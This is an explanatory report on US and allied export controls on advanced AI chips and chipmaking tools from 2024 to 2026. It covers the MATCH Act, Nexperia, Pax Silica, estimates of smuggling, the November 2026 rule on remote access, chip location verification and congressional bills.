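Like-minded governments have agreed on controls informally, outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each adopted them separately. In September 2024 BIS restricted exports of quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology, but waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, including Japan and Britain. A year later the European Commission added to the EU's common list several items that Wassenaar members had failed to adopt, including quantum computers.

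A small group of countries can impose controls without Russia's consent, and only the countries that make the product need to take part. For EUV machines, one government was enough. But each government can change its controls without asking the others, whereas CoCom's members could veto each other's sales. The public also does not know what each government promised in the January 2023 understanding.

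### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. It has nothing to do with advanced AI, but its case shows what can happen when an ally acts against a Chinese owner. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024.

On 30 September 2025, the day BIS published its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse decisions for a year at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government said it had found serious management failures and feared Europe would lose Nexperia's technology and production. At the request of other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam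 court soon suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

Dutch officials denied acting on American orders, but court papers showed that American officials had told them in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape the coming restrictions. Both accounts can be true, since the Dutch had their own concerns and also knew what American officials wanted.

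China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Most of the chips that Nexperia makes in Europe go to China for packaging, so carmakers on several continents were soon short of parts that cost a few cents each. The dispute eased largely through the talks between Trump and Xi in Busan. China began to allow exports for civilian use, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries on 10 November, and Karremans suspended his order nine days later, though the court's measures stayed in place.

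The Dutch government faced Chinese retaliation for a step that fitted American policy, and Washington then traded away its own rule in a negotiation that did not include the Netherlands. Other allies have reason to expect the same if they act against a Chinese company. China learned that it could put pressure on a European government through a product few people had considered strategic.

### Pax Silica

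The Trump administration's own project for allied cooperation is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, the project covers critical minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and aims to make its members less dependent on vulnerable supply chains. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration, which had 25 signatories by August 2026.

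The Netherlands sent representatives to the founding summit but was not among those seven, although the Elcano Royal Institute counts it as a member. Its uncertain position is a considerable gap in a chip alliance because the Netherlands makes every EUV machine.

The declaration states shared aims but does not oblige members to refuse any sale to China, and cooperation so far has mostly meant recruiting members and announcing projects. At the June 2026 summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced Pax Pass, a platform for members that ship valuable AI products through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The same week, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement committing them to favor pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing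 Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Countries find Pax Silica easy to join because it offers investment and requires little of them. It may help over several years if members build mines and refineries that weaken China's hold on rare earths, which would make it harder for Beijing to punish an ally for a new export control. But it does nothing to stop a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker from selling to SMIC, the gap that most concerns Congress.

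### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set allies a deadline to close that gap. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers in April 2026, and by early December it was close to becoming part of the annual defence bill. US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work in four steps:

1. Officials list the machines that China cannot make well enough or in sufficient numbers for itself. The list must include every DUV immersion machine. They also list the Chinese plants that matter most.
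2. American diplomats ask the allies that make such machines to stop selling them anywhere in China, and to stop selling or servicing any equipment at the listed plants.
3. At the deadline, officials certify for each ally either that it has matched the American controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security.
4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself on that ally's companies.

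The bill would extend American jurisdiction to any foreign machine with any American content, and to any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which covers practically all machines. The listed plants would include every plant belonging to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC, whether or not it makes advanced chips. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the nationwide ban.

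The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month, differs in several ways.

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers American controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay is harmful | Officials report that an ally has not matched the controls |
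| Servicing at listed plants | Needs a licence, which officials would refuse | Needs a licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, for example, the House version would give allies until 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension. The Senate version would give them until 19 May, or 17 August with its extension. The House version leaves officials less discretion because they would not have to judge whether diplomacy had run its course. It also forbids officials to use the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

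Under both versions of the bill, the Commerce Department can lift the American controls for an ally that adopts equivalent ones, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own. The December 2024 exemption worked similarly, but BIS decided which controls were good enough and could reverse its decision. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, considers moving that discretion from the executive to a statute the most important change in the bill.

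The negotiators made one late concession. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported in early December that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban. This brings the bill closer to the House committee's text, but if officials normally refuse permission, the effect will be the same as a ban. TradingCenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* notes that a refusal can stop a toolmaker from carrying out a contract, whereas a slow approval may only delay the revenue. According to *荷兰罕见硬气* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site 观察者网, JPMorgan analysts expect the remaining restrictions to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue to about 10 percent below their earlier forecast.

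### How the allies and China reacted

The Dutch government was unusually blunt in opposing the bill, calling its reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 18 November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The concession on servicing did not satisfy him. On 4 December he said the Dutch position had not changed and that, if the bill became law, his government would have to find a way to stop it from taking effect.

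The Dutch object mainly to who decides. The Netherlands already licenses these machines and would rather judge sales case by case than ban them all. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that drew on Reuters reports. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French trade minister said all the EU's instruments remained available but France would not act impulsively.

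One instrument the EU could use against the MATCH Act is its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. If the EU added the act to the statute, ASML would have to break either American or European law, so European governments have good reason to threaten this step rather than take it.

The public protest has come mostly from Europe, although Tokyo Electron may have more to lose than ASML. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also names Nikon and Canon among the bill's primary targets. AP (2026) reported that China put 40 Japanese organisations on export control and watch lists in February 2026 and another 40 some months later, citing Japan's rearmament at a time of tension over Taiwan. These measures were unrelated to chip machines, but they show how quickly Beijing could punish Japan for new controls. The tension over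 Taiwan also makes Japan more dependent on American protection and gives it reason to keep its objections to the bill private.

China's government has both threatened retaliation and courted the Dutch. In July, its embassy in Washington warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and the commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the bill becomes law. In late November, the Chinese foreign minister received his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, in Beijing, and they issued a joint declaration on continuing to consult each other about export controls. Berendsen told reporters there that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage.

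### Pressure or consent

Supporters of the MATCH Act can argue that relying on allied consent has not worked, since the allies agreed to controls in 2023 and China's stock of DUV machines then more than doubled. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), from a hawkish Washington advocacy group, presents the bill as closing the "allied gap" in American controls. American toolmakers can also fairly complain that they lose sales that foreign competitors can still make. The Dutch have given way before, over the EUV licence in 2019 and over the two older models in 2024.

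Those two cases are better evidence for a mixture of pressure and consent. In 2019 the Americans pressed in private, about one machine, and showed the Dutch why it mattered. In 2024 the Dutch acted under pressure from American jurisdiction, but through a Dutch rule that Dutch officials administer. The rule cost ASML little because China was buying so many other machines. The MATCH Act would restrict most of those other machines too, on a public deadline and against the Dutch government's declared opposition. The earlier cases are weak evidence of whether the Dutch would yield to that.

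A deadline in law could strengthen American negotiators, because a diplomat could truthfully tell The Hague that the controls will come anyway and that a Dutch version would at least leave Dutch officials in charge. Amuse on X, which supports Trump, disagrees, arguing that Congress would be telling the president in advance which offers he may accept, whereas ECRA asks him to seek allied agreement only "to the extent possible". The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the best and most sustainable route. Yet neither text provides any money for incentives, and the pressure is specified in much more detail.

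Washington's conduct makes allied consent harder to win. It is asking the Netherlands to give up sales of machines to Chinese chipmakers while it lets Nvidia sell H200s to Chinese internet companies and collects a quarter of the chips' value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to follow, and that Washington's frequent changes make their planning deeply uncertain. As a statute, the MATCH Act would be more stable than a BIS rule. But it covers only equipment, so the president could still bargain over many of the chips that such equipment is used to make.

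A wider ban would also do harm outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more of them. The ban would also give China another reason to build its own tools. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's equipment market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That growth happened under the existing controls, so it is hard to say how much a stricter law would add.

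The lack of Dutch consent would matter most for enforcement. ASML would probably obey an American order, because it relies on American parts, including light sources it makes in California. But BIS cannot easily see which machine an engineer repairs in Shanghai or what software he installs. Today it can ask Dutch licensing and customs officials, who hold the records and enforce their own law. If Washington overruled their government, those officials would have no duty to help.

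## Smuggling, rented computing power and the capacity to enforce, 2022 to 2026

BIS has trouble tracking chips abroad, so every chip rule since October 2022 has relied on sellers to check their customers and on investigators to catch buyers who lie.

### How many chips reached China

Researchers have to estimate the scale of chip smuggling from the cases that came to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, cloud companies that serve as fronts buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the stock on. The researchers gave each unknown, such as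 the number of front companies, a plausible range and ran many simulations. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they call those data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI computing power, approached the total from both ends:

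- On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for cases that nobody had discovered.
- On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then added a share for buyers who do without dealers.

Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combined two methods. The first gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

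| Estimate | Period | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are less independent than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Its central guess for that share is 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips it could document, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

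Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, but a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling. None of these figures includes the processors that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC through front companies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts their number at more than 2 million.

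Smuggling on this scale weakened the controls without making them useless. In October 2026 a rack of Nvidia's B300 processors sold for about $2.8 million in China, against $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Buyers would not pay nearly five times the normal price if they could easily get the chips. But the price gap also gives smugglers more than $2 million per rack to cover costs and risk, so stricter enforcement also raises the reward for smuggling.

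Official policy could matter more than smuggling. By May 2026, BIS had licensed roughly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled up to the end of 2025, though few of the licensed chips arrived.

### Prosecutions and budgets

The largest American prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro, a California company. The Justice Department accused several Supermicro employees, including an executive, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to a buyer that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors identify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but allege that most of the rest went there too. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public.

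The cases that have advanced further are much smaller. A plea agreement involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's list. In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud over server sales that prosecutors valued at $390 million. American investigators need this kind of help abroad because selling a controlled chip inside China is not a crime under Chinese law.

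BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to CNAS, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. The alleged Supermicro sales were worth thirteen times the mid-2025 budget. About $55 million of BIS's budget went to export enforcement, and enforcement funding had shrunk after inflation even as BIS took on controls against Russia and the new chip rules. CNAS estimates that smugglers made more than twice the enforcement budget from three reported cases.

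CNAS argues that more money for enforcement would pay for itself, since several known cases could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. Penalties of that size are plausible given ECRA's maximum fines, but BIS can collect them only from a company with assets within its reach, and a shell company usually has none. More investigators would help most against server makers and distributors, which have a business to lose.

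CSIS recommends posting more BIS officials in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, where they could work with local customs services. Computers and tracking software can produce leads, but people still have to check them by visiting warehouses.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began business in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The difference of about 50,000 is the largest unexplained gap in the public record, but it does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of those GPUs may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

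American authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department took over the criminal case in late 2025. The New York Times, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, reported that the transfer came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents, who had been working on the case for months. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

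BIS only put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had made the company famous. That day it also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed through the Malaysian company Speedmatrix. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

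Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect. That reason was much weaker by the end of 2025, when journalists were writing about the investigation and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. The delay also fits a wider pause in listings. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the month of the Busan truce, and had held back listings of DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The truce may explain the pause, but Megaspeed is a Singaporean company, and listing it would have done less diplomatic damage than listing a major Chinese company.

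How much the listing achieved is disputed. BIS did not mark any of the seven entries with Footnote 4, which would have extended the foreign direct product rule to goods made abroad for those companies. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed would have needed a licence for those anyway, but BIS will now presume that it should refuse one instead of judging applications case by case. The omission matters more for weaker foreign-made chips, which the separate rule does not cover. Private companies had already done much of what a listing does. Nvidia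 stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the listing, and the owner of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract with the company in April 2026.

### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company that cannot import an H100 can rent one in Malaysia, and for three years it was unclear whether American rules forbade this. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sold "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, which many companies took to cover only chips that the entity bought. BIS had also advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

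BIS added to the confusion in May 2025 when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which left some companies unsure whether the 2023 restriction on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Some sellers may have broken the restriction during that year while believing that BIS had abandoned it.

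The rule on remote access came out on 15 November 2026 and took effect four days later. BIS (2026) attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and said it would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS again used ECRA to act without inviting comments first. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

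**The threshold.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The restriction follows ownership, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. TPP is the measure of chip speed that BIS adopted in 2023, and the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips to which these companies have access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

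12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. A developer training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips, so the limit also covers projects far smaller than the largest ones. The limit is fixed, like the old 2,000 MTOPS limit on computers, and National Law Review calculates that 223 of the newer B300s are enough to exceed it. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will apply to ever smaller groups of chips as chips get faster.

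BIS adds up capacity across sites that share resources or workloads, even if only a network connects them, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Suppose a Norwegian operator rents 500 H100s to a Shanghai company at one site and 300 at another, and the company uses them together. Neither contract reaches the limit of about 758 chips, but the total of 800 comes to about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator's suppliers would need a licence. The rule also covers intermediaries, so they would still need one if a French company rented the chips to train a model for the Shanghai company.

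A supplier cannot simply avoid asking about a data centre's customers, because "knowledge" in BIS's regulations includes awareness of a high probability of a forbidden use. The supplier has to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether people or companies in embargoed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even a supplier who needs no licence must warn the buyer that a later change of customers could require one.

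A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027. BIS will judge applications case by case, so a licence is possible, but the rule has no provision for applications still undecided on that date.

The rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those that rank videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction contradicts this by implying that operators of these systems also need a licence after 90 days.

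The separate licence requirement for countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) applies regardless of how the buyer will use the chips. BIS will consider how well each country runs its export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties and the number and type of chips. Holland & Knight reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

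The rule also makes it harder for foundries to treat a processor as an ordinary chip if its designer is not on an approved list. Although the rule is aimed at Chinese customers, it immediately disrupts Israeli designers of advanced chips unless BIS has already approved them.

BIS also claims that the 2023 rule always applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks this as a ban that existed for years without anyone noticing. If BIS's reading is right, the 2023 controls were not enforced against some of the largest users of rented chips.

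The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power from an American provider's domestic data centres. American officials can at least inspect them and subpoena their owners, which they cannot easily do in Johor.

BIS's own rule also requires it to handle licence applications from five countries that were buying large numbers of chips, applications from existing data centres with a February deadline, and monthly reports. If BIS lacks the staff to decide quickly, harmless buyers will wait along with suspicious ones, but the rule will change little if BIS approves applications without checking them.

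### Why Congress was asked as well

ECRA's main powers concern goods that move or change hands, but when a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a Chinese customer, the chips neither move nor change owner. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that officials thought they needed a new statute. The House passed the bill, but by mid-November it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

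The November rule goes ahead without that statute by treating a change of use as a transfer. If the Malaysian operator switches from serving Thai banks to serving a Beijing AI company, BIS counts the switch itself as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs a licence.

This reasoning is stronger for sellers than for operators. ECRA lets BIS restrict exports based on how the buyer will use the goods, and a supplier who ships chips to a data centre serving Chinese customers fits that power fairly well. An operator who bought its chips lawfully two years ago and then signs a new customer has not transferred anything in the usual sense. WilmerHale also observes that the rule requires existing operators to get licences within 90 days without identifying the prohibition the licences would exempt them from.

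ECRA shields BIS from most lawsuits over how it makes its rules. But an operator facing a fine could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and a court might agree. A statute would remove much of that risk and make it harder for a later administration to return to the old interpretation. Nvidia says it supports a law authorising the restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

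### How a chip can prove where it is

One way to check a chip's location uses timed signals:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

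Critics cited by CSIS say a smuggler could fool such checks with relays or artificial delays. That is a good objection to software that trusts an internet address, but a weaker one to signed and timed replies, because relays and delays only make a chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, someone would have to extract its key and put it in a device there.

The larger weakness is that the check can prove a chip is near a server but not that it is in China. A slow reply may come from a poor connection. A chip may fail to reply because someone has smuggled it, switched it off or put it in a data centre with no internet link, as some owners do for security. Large cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once.

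Knowing a chip's location doesn't tell BIS who is using it. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a contractor for the Chinese military. Location checks therefore address diversion but not remote access, for which BIS still depends on the operator's customer records.

Owners can install inventory software on their servers to record which chips are running and report on their condition. Inspectors can compare the list with sales records if the owner shares it. Physical audits require no special features in the chip, but they show only what was there on the day. A broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

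### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. At the start of December 2026, members of Congress were trying to add it, among other bills, to the defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, quotes the revised text at length and compares its deadlines with the original ones.

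| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | House committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Sellers must report failed checks and signs of tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Officials finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

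If the president signed the committee's text on 20 December 2026, the first checks would become compulsory by December 2027, and any stronger ones might not follow until December 2030. These are deadlines, so the Commerce Department could act sooner.

The bill also gives officials wide discretion over what counts as a mechanism. It could be software, hardware, or "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the Commerce Department could choose audits alone. Rehman objects that periodic inspections give an owner time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. The bill would allow the department to record where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it, but would not require it to. Such a record would be the nearest thing to the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discussed.

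Industry's main objection was that the mandate might be infeasible. According to CSIS, the argument is that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years, the network of trusted servers doesn't exist, and many data centres block outside connections. This was a serious objection to a 180-day deadline for new hardware, but it is much less convincing for software on existing chips. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the necessary firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, while designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. The committee's version also requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

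The risk to customers' trust is harder to dismiss. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, but buyers elsewhere may also prefer a chip that does not send information to an American company. CSIS says that the 2025 bill did not require a remote off-switch, which should make the checks easier for foreign buyers to accept.

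### Nvidia starts tracking

Nvidia weakened the case that tracking chips' locations is infeasible by building much of the system itself. In December 2025 it introduced software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that uses network delays to estimate where a chip is running. At first the software was optional, and Nvidia did not automatically receive customers' location data. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips.

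Within weeks Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. These companies must use the software to confirm the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery. It announced the wider requirement days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate, so the hearing may have influenced the timing as much as any new evidence of smuggling did.

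Nvidia had already tightened its terms less publicly. In 2026 it cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, and that summer its sales staff told cloud companies around the world that, in future deals, at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from customers outside China. BIS later used a similar threshold, claiming that a licence was already necessary when Chinese users took more than half of a data centre's capacity. Nvidia reportedly gave its instruction orally, so outsiders would struggle to check whether anyone enforces it.

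A company that controls the supply of scarce chips can impose such conditions faster than Congress or BIS, and its customers have a strong reason to comply. But Nvidia earns money from the sales it is supposed to police, and it can relax its conditions when attention fades. It has not said what happens to a customer who refuses. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports that Nvidia promised in December 2025 to revisit Megaspeed's data centres but would not say eleven months later whether it had done so. At the start of December 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000.

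## 2025 and 2026: Congress tries to write chip controls into law

Since 2025, a growing group in Congress has tried to put limits on chip sales into a statute. Nvidia can drop the conditions it sets for its customers and BIS can withdraw its own rules, but neither could change a statute alone.

### First refusal for American buyers

The most promising attempt in 2025 was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. If Nvidia had 30,000 advanced chips to sell and an American cloud company ordered 25,000, only 5,000 would have been left for a Chinese internet company that wanted 10,000. The act was weaker than a ban because it would have limited sales to China only when there were too few chips to fill every order.

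The Senate approved the act in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, which passed 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign to remove it, with the White House's support. Banks later told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. That figure comes from an opponent of Nvidia's campaign, but Eastland, Khawam and Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) all link the act's removal to White House opposition.

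The House passed the final defence bill without the GAIN AI Act in the same week that Trump announced, on 8 December 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The bill still included limits on investment in China, which continued a programme that Trump had kept. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) notes that Congress added a way for investors to ask officials in confidence whether the rules cover a planned deal. Chipmakers had no comparable reason to accept the GAIN AI Act.

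A month later the administration adopted part of the idea. BIS's January 2026 rule requires exporters of H200s to China to certify that the sale will not delay an American customer's order. But BIS wrote that condition and can relax it, which the sponsors had wanted to prevent. In December, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have kept the existing restrictions in place for more than two years.

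### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took a different approach with his AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat some chip sales much like arms sales and ban others. It applies to exports to China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, and to other countries under an American arms embargo if the secretary of state designates them. According to Khawam, the text that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 sorts advanced chips into two groups.

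| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X | Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200 |
| What the Commerce Department must do | Notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 during the summer recess | Refuse the licence |
| What Congress can do | Pass a joint resolution blocking the sale | Nothing further is needed |

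The restricted group also includes any chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 and reaches the processing thresholds for covered chips. This clause is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fall just short of a limit, as it did with the H20. If Nvidia released a new chip slightly weaker than a Blackwell in 2027, that chip would be banned, while the older H200 would only be subject to review.

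The drafters also tried to stop officials from loosening the law by redefining its terms. The text Mast offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), measures chips by TPP and performance density as BIS's regulations defined them on 1 January 2026. BIS could therefore rewrite the formula for its own rules without changing which chips the statute covers. The Senate version, published by GovInfo, uses the list of embargoed countries as it stood on the same date.

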